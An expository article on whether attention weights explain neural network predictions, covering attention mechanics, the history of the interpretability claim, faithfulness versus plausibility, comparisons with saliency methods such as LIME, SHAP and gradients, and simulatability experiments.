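# Attention weights as explanations of neural networks

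## Attention weights and the claim that they explain

In machine learning, attention is a computation that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average. A neural network that classifies film reviews, for example, holds a vector for each word and has to combine these into a single vector before it can classify the review. Each word's share of the average is its attention weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The network computes new weights for every input, so a word that gets the largest weight in one review may get a weight near zero in the next.

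Most of the numbers inside a neural network mean nothing to a human reader. Attention weights seem to be an exception because there is one per word, and software can display them by colouring the text. Many researchers have therefore offered them as explanations, reasoning that the words with the largest weights led the model to its output. *SPEAR* (2026), which applies attention to spectral data, attributes the popularity of this interpretation to the weights being specific to each input. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 over whether this interpretation is correct.

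### From scores to weights

Attention uses three kinds of vector. The query represents the information needed at the current step. Each input position has a key, which the network matches against the query, and a value, which goes into the average. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) compares the query to a question asked of the input. When a network captions an image, for instance, its internal state at each step can serve as the query that determines which parts of the image are used to produce the next word.

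Keys and values come from hidden states. A hidden state is the vector a network holds for an input position after earlier layers have processed it, and it usually includes information from other positions. Some networks multiply each hidden state by one learned matrix to get the key and by another to get the value. Others use the hidden state itself as both key and value.

Given a query $q$, keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, a scoring function first compares the query with each key and returns a score $e_i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and the weights average the values:

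$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i$$

The result $c$, the context vector, goes to the rest of the network. Together, the weights that one query assigns form an attention distribution.

Two scoring functions are in common use. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the additive one:

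$$e_i = w^\top \tanh(W_1 k_i + W_2 q)$$

Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $w$. The formula amounts to a small neural network with one hidden layer, which takes in a key and a query and outputs a number. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used the scaled dot product instead:

$$e_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. A dot product multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the results, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when they point the same way. It is faster to compute than the additive score, but it tends to grow with the number of components, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ corrects for that. Suppose the keys have 64 components, as in Vaswani and colleagues' model, and the raw dot products for three words are 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, softmax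 would give the first word more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. In that range small changes to the scores hardly alter the weights, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting tiny gradients hamper training. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces the scores to 2, 1 and 0.

The choice of scoring function has mattered little in the debate about explanation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested both additive and scaled dot-product scoring and found broadly comparable results.

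Take the scores 2, 1 and 0 as belonging to a very short review, "boring slow film".

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| slow | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| film | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.67. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. Each extra point of score multiplies a weight by about 2.72 relative to the others, so "boring", which scores two points more than "film", has more than seven times its weight. Even "film" keeps some weight, because an exponential is never zero. If each value were a single number, say −3 for "boring", −1 for "slow" and 0 for "film", the weighted average would be about −2.2, and the network would compute its prediction from that average.

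An attention heatmap shades each word in proportion to its weight, so "boring" is dark, "slow" is pale and "film" is almost blank. The weight of 0.67 on "boring" is that word's share of an average, and it does not alone show that the word caused the verdict. Jain and Wallace print a heatmap for a real negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", and remark that it is tempting to conclude from it that "waste" is largely responsible for the negative verdict.

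### One attention layer or many

The experiments on attention as explanation use two rather different kinds of network, and a result from one may not hold for the other.

The older kind is a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top. A recurrent network reads a text word by word, updating its hidden state at each step. Jain and Wallace mostly used a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which reads the text both forwards and backwards, so that the hidden state for each word carries information from both sides. The attention layer scores the hidden states $h_t$ against a query and averages them into $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. A final layer with parameters $\theta$ then computes the prediction $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. If the task supplies a second text, such as a question about a news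 article, the query comes from that text. In one of their film-review datasets, the average review is 179 words long. A review of that length yields a single attention distribution of 179 weights, one step before the output, so it is clear which numbers to plot in a heatmap.

A transformer offers no such obvious choice. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence and used attention to relate words to one another. In self-attention, each position in a text has its own query, which is applied to the positions of the same text. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values, and then joins their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Residual connections add the input of each of these two steps to its output, so information can also reach higher layers without passing through any attention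 weight.

Their translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder has six layers with eight heads each. A source sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore produces 6 × 8 × 20 = 960 attention distributions in the encoder alone. The decoder also has six layers, each with two attention steps, which adds another 96 heads. To draw a heatmap, a researcher has to pick a layer, a head and a position, or find a rule for combining them.

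In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction between models such as BERT, a widely used transformer for text, which contain attention by design, and recurrent networks, to which researchers generally add an attention layer. Current large language models are transformers, so findings on recurrent classifiers apply to them only indirectly. Researchers still use the recurrent design, though. In *Predicting depth of anaesthesia from single-channel EEG*, Kriplani, Kumar and Singh (2026) place additive attention over a BiLSTM to estimate how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, and they list interpretability as one of the system's merits.

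### How the claim arose

Attention began as a way to improve machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their quality fell sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one hidden state per source word and used attention weights to compute a new weighted average of these states for each word of the translation. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 on an English–French test.

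Reading attention weights as explanations began as a by-product. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the bright squares ran backwards across the phrase, as expected from the reversed word order. They wrote that such a grid shows which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". Their account of the hidden states complicates this a little, since each state contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words near its position.

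A year later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to images in *Show, Attend and Tell*, training a network to write captions. The network divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 regions and computes 196 attention weights for each word of the caption. To display the weights, the researchers enlarged the grid sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the picture. They said that this adds "an extra layer of interpretability" to the output. They also used it to get a sense of why the network had written wrong captions, such as one that mentions a clock in a woman's hand. This goes further than the translation grids did, because it offers the weights as a diagnosis of errors. Xu and colleagues also noted that the image areas behind neighbouring grid cells overlap heavily, so a bright patch on the heatmap shows only roughly which part of the image it corresponds to.

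The claim mattered more in medicine, where a doctor might act on it. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) presented a model that predicts heart failure from a patient's record of past visits. They trained and tested it on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. It scored 0.87, level with an ordinary recurrent network and well above the 0.79 of logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Its main selling point was interpretability. They argued that recurrence in the hidden states makes the standard design hard to interpret, because each state blends in earlier visits. RETAIN therefore encodes each visit separately and uses recurrent networks only to generate the attention weights.

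Finding the visits that contribute to a prediction is then "straightforward", in their words, because they are the ones with the largest attention weights. But they cautioned that the visit weight shows which visit was influential but not why, a caveat that later users of attention often left out. To estimate the influence of single diagnoses, they computed each medical code's contribution as a product of the visit weight, a second set of weights over the components of the visit vector, the learned encoding of the code and the parameters of the output layer.

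Their example was a single patient whose early visits concerned skin problems and whose later visits concerned the heart. The skin codes contributed little and the heart codes a lot, "as expected". When they fed the visits to the model in reverse order, the predicted risk fell from about 25 per cent to 9 per cent. This is good evidence that the model uses the order of events, but it doesn't test whether the weights rank the visits correctly.

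Vaswani and colleagues made a milder version of the claim about Transformers. They mentioned as a "side benefit" that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and reported that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to the grammar and meaning of sentences. Jain and Wallace wrote in 2019 that the prevailing view in language processing was that attention weights explain a model's predictions.

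Researchers still claim that attention weights explain predictions, though they now usually acknowledge the dispute. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a description of a legal case and predicts which statutes apply. A transformer encodes each sentence of the case separately. Each statute has its own attention heads, which weight the sentences using queries derived from the statute's text. When the system predicts a statute, it outputs the top-weighted sentence from each head as the explanation. For the section of the Indian Penal Code on theft in a dwelling, it selected a sentence in which the complainant finds the storeroom open and the machinery gone. Pawar and colleagues describe such sentences as the ones "most responsible" for the prediction. They acknowledge the debate over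 attention and reply that the explanations proved useful in their evaluation.

### What counts as an explanation

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation", which has several meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects what caused the model's output. A program that learns from human-written justifications to produce similar ones will sound plausible, but its text may have no connection with how the model reached its output. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a flawed classifier labels reviews negative because they end in an exclamation mark, a heatmap that shades only the exclamation mark is faithful but would baffle most readers.

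The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their view, faithfulness comes in degrees, and the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

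The early evidence for attention looks weaker in this light. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments agreed well with intuition, Xu and colleagues said much the same of their image maps, and Choi and colleagues pointed to a patient whose heatmap made medical sense. These reports support the plausibility of attention as an explanation. They are also compatible with its faithfulness, since a network that translates well may depend on the words a human translator would pick out, but they cannot establish it.

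Explanations can also be post-hoc or intrinsic. A post-hoc explanation comes from running a separate procedure on a trained model, such as deleting each word of "boring slow film" in turn and noting how far the verdict shifts. An intrinsic explanation consists of quantities that the model computes anyway to produce its output, such as the weight of 0.67 on "boring". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, which he divides into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

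Authors disagree on whether attention is an intrinsic or a post-hoc explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of models for anaesthetists, treats attention as an intrinsic tool but warns that the weights are not importance scores. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes the display of attention weights as post-hoc because it observes correlations in a trained model without intervening on the mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim like any other, and that the explanations it covers must pass the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc ones.

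Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, such as the claim that a model classified a review as negative because of the word "boring". A global explanation describes how a model behaves across inputs, such as the claim that a certain attention head links verbs to their direct objects. Bibal and colleagues observe that attention is mostly used for local explanations, though some studies of transformers seek global ones.

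The claim that attention weights explain a model raises several questions, which can have different answers. Is a separate explanation step unnecessary because the model computes the weights itself? Which of Lipton's forms of transparency do the weights provide, if any, and do they explain single outputs or whole models? Experiments on faithfulness test whether inputs with high weights are the ones that change the output, and whether a very different attention distribution could have led to the same prediction. If an input's weight doesn't match its influence, something in the network must cause the mismatch, and certain tasks or training methods may reduce it. What do people conclude when they look at a heatmap? And does each finding on the recurrent classifiers of 2019 still hold for transformers?

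## Reading weights from a jointly trained model without a post-hoc step

The case for skipping a separate explanation step rests on how researchers train and run attention models. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the attention weights together with all the other parameters, on the same loss.
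2. The trained model computes the weights in every forward pass, meaning every time it goes from an input to an output, and it uses them to get there.
3. Anyone who runs the model can therefore read the weights off, without a second model, altered inputs or a backward pass (the computation that works back from the output to obtain gradients).
4. So the weights already explain the output, and a post-hoc method is unnecessary.

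Applied papers often make versions of this argument. *Machine Learning for Designing Perovskites and Perovskite‐Inspired Solar Materials* says that attention, unlike the post-hoc method SHAP, learns the importance of each input during training. Training sets the matrices that produce the attention weights, and that wording confuses the two. *Framework for developing explainable artificial intelligence models for neglected tropical disease diagnosis* (2026) draws the same contrast for diagnostic images, but adds that researchers still dispute whether the weights alone are explanations. *Deep Learning for Predicting Progression of Patellofemoral Osteoarthritis* (2023), a study of knee X-rays, chooses a trainable attention module over Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that builds heatmaps from gradients. It objects that Grad-CAM needs extra computation on a trained network and that the heatmaps do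 not affect the network's parameters.

### What the shortcut saves

Step 3 is right that attention weights are cheap. The alternatives all require more work, but the amount varies enormously.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. In the variant called gradient × input, the user multiplies that gradient by the word's own vector, which gives one signed score per word:

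$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many points along a path from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion deletes or blanks out each word in turn.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a model's output by fitting a second model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes how this works for text. LIME makes many copies of the document, replaces a random set of words in each with a placeholder, and runs the original model on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output for each copy based on which words remain, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original document. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

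SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the output among the words as if they were players sharing a prize. The Shapley value of word $i$ is its average effect when added to every possible subset $S$ of the other words:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of words and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, so in practice programs sample subsets.

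| Method | Model runs for a text of $n$ words |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward pass |
| Gradient, gradient × input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, for $m$ steps along the path |
| Occlusion | $n + 1$ forward passes |
| LIME | 1 forward pass per altered copy |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ forward passes |
| Shapley values, sampled | 1 forward pass per sampled subset |

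For a film review of 179 words, occlusion takes 180 passes, and exact Shapley values would take about 8 × 10⁵³. Reading attention weights avoids this computation, but it saves little compared with gradients. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a gradient takes one line of code in a standard framework and that a forward plus a backward pass is still extremely efficient. Efficiency alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer attention weights to gradients.

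### A loss with no term for explanation

A widely used taxonomy classes attention as an "intrinsic" explanation method, which lends the argument some support. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanation methods into three groups. Visualisation methods, such as gradients and occlusion, highlight the parts of an input that strongly influence the output. Model distillation, where the paper places LIME and SHAP, trains a simpler model to imitate the network. Intrinsic methods are networks built to give an explanation along with the output.

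They put attention in the intrinsic group, and list beside it a separate type that they call joint training. The name invites confusion, because they do not mean that attention parameters are trained alongside the rest of the network. They mean that designers add a second task, producing explanations, and train the network on both tasks at once. The general form of the loss has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\lambda\, L(y_n, y') + L(e_n, e')\big]$$

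The first part compares predictions with correct outputs over $N$ examples, and the second compares explanations with target explanations. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts, and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters.

Ordinary attention is trained only to improve the prediction. If the network can classify "boring slow film" equally well with most of the weight on "boring" or most of it on "film", the loss does not favour the more informative heatmap. Ras and colleagues describe intrinsic networks as able to optimise performance and the quality of explanations together, which fits their joint-training type but not ordinary attention.

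Adding the second part does not guarantee faithfulness either. When the target explanations are human-written sentences, the loss rewards resemblance to them, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Ras and colleagues note that such data are hard to obtain and that the generated explanations are sometimes inconsistent.

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, adopt much of this taxonomy. Because intrinsic methods are tied to the model's training and output, they expect these methods to be more faithful than post-hoc ones. But they add that built-in explanations, though produced without a separate step, still need post-hoc validation before anyone draws conclusions from them.

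The missing term is also a problem for post-hoc methods. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces their failures to the same root cause, that standard training optimises for prediction and creates no set of variables meant for explanation. Gradients and occlusion have to work with whatever network that training produces.

### From use to importance

Steps 1 to 3 establish that the weights are part of the computation that produced the output, whereas LIME's coefficients belong to a different model that played no role in it. The weights also can't be freely detached from the network, since they depend on the parameters that produce them, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argued in 2019. However, step 4 also assumes that the size of a weight measures how important the input was, which joint training does not establish.

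The three-word review, with its values of −3, −1 and 0 and its weighted average of −2.24, is enough to show the gap. Negative numbers indicate a bad review. Suppose that deleting a word leaves the other scores and values unchanged, and that an empty review gets 0. The methods then give these results:

| Word | Attention weight | Weight × value | Effect of the word by occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
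| boring | 0.67 | −2.00 | −1.51 | −2.19 |
| slow | 0.24 | −0.24 | +0.40 | −0.23 |
| film | 0.09 | 0.00 | +0.22 | +0.18 |

All four columns rank "boring" first, so a heatmap would not mislead anyone about the main word. By occlusion, "slow" makes the verdict milder, because removing it shifts most of its share of the average to "boring". The attention weight of 0.24 cannot show this because softmax never returns a negative number, although Ras and colleagues write that attention heatmaps can show the sign of each weight. The post-hoc columns also disagree with each other. Occlusion and Shapley values even give "slow" opposite signs, because occlusion removes a word from the full review only, while the Shapley value averages the word's effect over the full review and all the smaller reviews.

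Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar contrast for a trained model with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output layer. For long texts in which every word is different, and with a single head, LIME's coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, w \cdot (\alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t)$$

where $w$ holds the parameters of the output layer, and $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value at the same position in a text made up entirely of placeholders. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ appears in the formula, which helps to explain why attention and LIME often agree to some extent. But it appears multiplied by the value and by the output layer, both of which a heatmap omits. If $w \cdot v_t$ is zero, the later layer cancels the word's contribution however large its weight. Their formula for the gradient also includes the output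 layer. They conclude that post-hoc methods give more useful insights than the weights alone. The proof covers a single layer without residual connections, so it demonstrates the problem in a simple case and does not measure its size in a large transformer.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives another case. If two positions hold identical values, shifting weight from one to the other changes the heatmap but not the output of the attention step, so the prediction stays the same.

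Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, offer terms for describing what goes wrong in step 4. They split an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is any objective information taken from the model, such as attention weights, gradients or parameters, and they stress that it has no inherent meaning. An interpretation is a hypothesis about what role the evidence plays in the model's computation. They write the explanation as $E = g(e, x, \hat{y}, M)$, where the interpretation $g$ takes the evidence $e$, the input $x$, the prediction $\hat{y}$ and the model $M$.

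Rizzo and colleagues treat the simplest attention model as three operations in sequence. It encodes the input, averages the encodings using the weights, and decodes the result into an output. The weights are evidence about the averaging. The usual hypothesis is that each weight describes how important the corresponding word is to the output. This also depends on the encoding and decoding, because it assumes that each encoding still represents its own word and that the decoder uses the encodings in proportion to their weights. Rizzo and colleagues write that research has disproved this hypothesis. That is too strong as a general claim, because Bibal and colleagues cite work in which the weights do correlate with importance measures on tasks that involve two texts, such as translation.

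In linear regression, the evidence is the list of coefficients, which describes the whole model because the prediction is just a sum of coefficients times features. If the features are on the same scale, it follows from the formula that a larger coefficient means a larger contribution. With attention, the hypothesis that a larger weight means a larger contribution needs testing. The distinction between evidence and interpretation also applies to SHAP. Its evidence is a set of predictions on altered inputs, and its interpretation is that a simple additive model reproduces the network's behaviour near the original input.

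Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, attribute the problem to models that are only partly interpretable. In a recurrent classifier, they accept the weighted sum as interpretable, but not the hidden states it combines, because each state may contain information from other positions. An anaesthetist who sees a high weight at one moment of a brain recording may infer that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia, but according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, the mathematics does not support that inference.

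### Choices left after training

The argument also requires a single set of weights to read. A recurrent classifier with one attention layer has such a set, and steps 2 and 3 hold almost literally for it. With a transformer, one still has to choose the layer, head and query position.

Lopardo and colleagues describe the usual procedure for a classifier. The model's input begins with a special token whose final vector serves for the classification, so they keep only the weights that this token's query assigns. That leaves one distribution per head, and in their model the heads often concentrate on different parts of the text. Researchers then take either the average or the maximum over heads for each word. The two can rank words differently. Suppose two heads assign these weights:

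| | boring | slow | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average puts "slow" first and the maximum puts "boring" first. Even if the two agreed, that would not show that the ranking was correct. In one sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, both the average and the maximum ranked "popular" first, while LIME and all the gradient methods they tried did not. With a deeper model, the researcher also has to choose a layer. Training does not determine any of these choices, and a researcher who tries several and keeps the most sensible-looking heatmap is selecting for plausibility.

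In practice, the weights may not be available to read. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention quickly on graphics processors, works through the keys and values in blocks. It adds each block's contribution to running totals and discards the intermediate numbers, so it never stores the full table of weights in the processor's main memory. The output is the same as with ordinary attention, but a user who wants the weights has to recompute them from the queries and keys or switch to a slower implementation that stores them.

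Papers differ on how much processing turns an intrinsic explanation into a post-hoc one. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review of 371 studies, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues mention attention maps both as an explanation that can be inherent in the architecture and as an example of post-hoc visual explanation. They classed 305 of the studies as post-hoc and only 21 as intrinsically interpretable, a split that depends partly on where they draw this line. Papers agree more about heavier processing. *LIG* (2026) treats attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, as post-hoc analysis, and *GRAF-VLA* (2026) also lists it as post-hoc, along with methods that scale attention by gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses the weights to calculate Shapley values, a standard post-hoc method.

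A workable test of whether a weight is shown without a post-hoc step is whether the displayed number occurs in the model's own forward pass. A single weight from one head passes, but an average over heads generally fails, because a transformer combines the heads' outputs and never averages their weights. By this strict standard, most transformer heatmaps involve a small post-hoc step. That alone is no objection to them, but their makers can't defend them by saying that the model computed the displayed numbers. Methods that use gradients also lose the saving in step 3, since they need a backward pass.

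### The challenge from saliency methods

Once attention needs processing and validation like any other method, its advantage over the others is less obvious. Bastings and Filippova argued this in 2020, observing that papers on attention as explanation usually aim to find which input words mattered most for a prediction. The implied user, they noted, is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Input saliency methods, such as gradient × input and occlusion, exist for this purpose. They typically take account of the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight reflects one point along it. For this goal and user, Bastings and Filippova wrote, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention".

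They also found it ironic that researchers test attention weights by comparing them with gradients, since a developer could simply use the gradients if they are good enough to serve as the standard. They cited a 2019 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods matched source words to translated words better than attention did, even though the practice of displaying attention weights began with translation.

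Bibal and colleagues gave two replies. First, they argued that models learn attention to improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as an explanation, without additional post-hoc tools. This is a good reason to want attention to be faithful, but it isn't evidence that attention is faithful, and using the weights saves little computation compared with a post-hoc method that needs a single backward pass. Second, they argued that the debate prompted researchers to develop ways of making attention more explanatory. This supports the research programme, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose a method for an existing model.

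A better defence of attention is that the alternatives also have weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova concede that occlusion can mislead, because a text with a word blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may drop because the input is odd and not because the word is important. Madsen and colleagues report that supposedly faithful importance measures often disagree with one another, and that their faithfulness varies with the task and the model. A developer who switches from attention to saliency therefore still has to test the result. Saliency is nonetheless the better default for showing which inputs influenced a prediction, because saliency methods at least aim to measure an input's effect on the output. Bastings and Filippova challenge only this use of attention. They regard its role inside a model, including what particular transformer heads do, as a perfectly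 justified subject of research.

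## Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Saliency methods may rank input words better, but attention weights could still make a model more transparent. Lipton defines transparency as some understanding of a model's mechanism and divides it into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it, decomposable if a person can understand what each part means, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves. Attention weights help somewhat with decomposability, but little with simulatability and almost not at all with algorithmic transparency.

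### Working through a model by hand

Lipton's test of simulatability requires that a person be able to take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he expects the disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude because human capacity is so limited.

The attention step of a one-layer classifier passes this test if the text is very short. Anyone with a calculator can turn the scores for "boring slow film" into weights and average the values. For a 179-word review with hidden states of 256 components, the averaging alone takes 179 × 256 = 45,824 multiplications, or nearly 13 hours at one per second. Computing those hidden states in the recurrent network underneath takes much longer. A BiLSTM of ordinary size, with word vectors of 300 components and 128 hidden units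 in each direction, needs about 78 million multiplications, or two and a half years at the same pace, so nobody can simulate the whole model.

GPT-2 small, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Its attention is causal, meaning that each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each head therefore computes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 weights, and all the heads together compute 72,072,000. Reading them at one per second would take 2.3 years. If only the prediction of the next token matters, the last layer's weights can be skipped except those for the final token's query, but that still leaves 66 million weights.

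| | One-layer classifier, 179 words | GPT-2 small, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention distributions | 1 | 144,000 |
| Attention weights | 179 | 72,072,000 |
| Multiplications to average the values | 45,824 | 4.6 billion |
| Multiplications by the learned matrices that build the hidden states | 78 million | 85 billion |

Lipton distinguishes a model's size from the work needed to compute one prediction. A decision tree with thousands of nodes may need only a dozen comparisons to make a prediction. With attention, no part of the calculation can be skipped entirely, because softmax gives every available position some weight.

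Lipton argues that a deep decision tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Guessing the output from the explanation

Most experiments on simulatability use an easier test, which measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output without requiring them to calculate anything. A good summary could pass this test even if the model is far too large for a person to work through.

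Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks a few words from it, and a "layperson" has to guess the label from those words. A guess succeeds if it matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong. The classifiers in the comparison below were recurrent networks with softmax attention, and the layperson was a simple model that treats the message as an unordered set of words. The percentages give the share of successful guesses.

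| Dataset | Words shown | Random words | Gradient × input | Erasure | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 5 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 10 | 67.3 | 86.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| AG News (news topics) | 10 | 92.4 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 10 | 58.3 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 4 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

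Attention ranked first on every dataset, with a clear lead over gradients in most cases and a small one over erasure. The erasure method partly depended on attention, since it repeatedly blanked out the word with the largest attention weight and reran the classifier. In a human test, two annotators guessed the labels of 200 IMDB reviews from shuffled clouds of five words. Their guesses matched the classifier's output 89 per cent of the time when the words were selected by attention and 74 per cent when they were selected by gradients.

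This is good evidence that attention picks out informative words in recurrent classifiers, but weaker evidence of faithfulness. Treviso and Martins themselves present successful communication as a criterion of plausibility. A reader who sees "boring" and "waste" will guess that a review is negative whether or not the classifier relied on those words. On AG News, even ten random words gave a communication success rate of 92 per cent.

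One of their side experiments shows another way a high score can mislead. They trained an explainer model and a layperson model together, so the two could adapt to each other. On SNLI, the trained layperson then guessed correctly 93.5 per cent of the time from messages of about three words, while people who saw the same messages were right 58 per cent of the time. Apparently the two models had developed a code that conveyed the answer but made little sense to a human reader.

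*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test for language models. The predictor sees ten similar questions, with the model's answers and explanations of those answers, and must estimate how likely the model is to answer "yes" to a new question that comes without an explanation. The questions cover twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor cannot succeed just by knowing the subject. GPT-4 served as the predictor. In the attention condition, each explanation listed the 25 tokens that scored highest on the attention weights of the model's final layer.

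The list made no difference on average. Mills and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The gap was 0.10 for flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and 0.08 for vicuna-7b, both with attention and without any explanation. Results varied by topic. With flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl, attention reduced the gap from 0.11 to 0.08 on questions about who is in the wrong in a personal conflict, but increased it from 0.19 to 0.22 on questions about sycophancy. Counterfactual examples, written rationalisations and integrated gradients did not reliably help either.

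Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, using an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough verbal description of that model cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.30, and the model's actual parameters cut it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use an explanation that contained the relevant information. Ten human labellers, working 40 hours each on a sample of the questions, also did no better overall with any type of explanation, although lists of salient words helped them on hiring decisions. The result covers only one way of presenting attention, a list of 25 tokens from the last layer, which leaves out the weights themselves and everything in the earlier layers.

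A newer experiment suggests that the list format was part of the problem. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of a language model's answer to one question about a passage, then asked it to predict the model's answer to a second question. They did this for three models. The explanations named the most influential parts of the input, which Hong and Roth identified by altering the input rather than from attention weights. Naming the top word changed the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while naming the top sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. An attention heatmap over single words might therefore not help predict a model's answers, even if it ranked the words perfectly.

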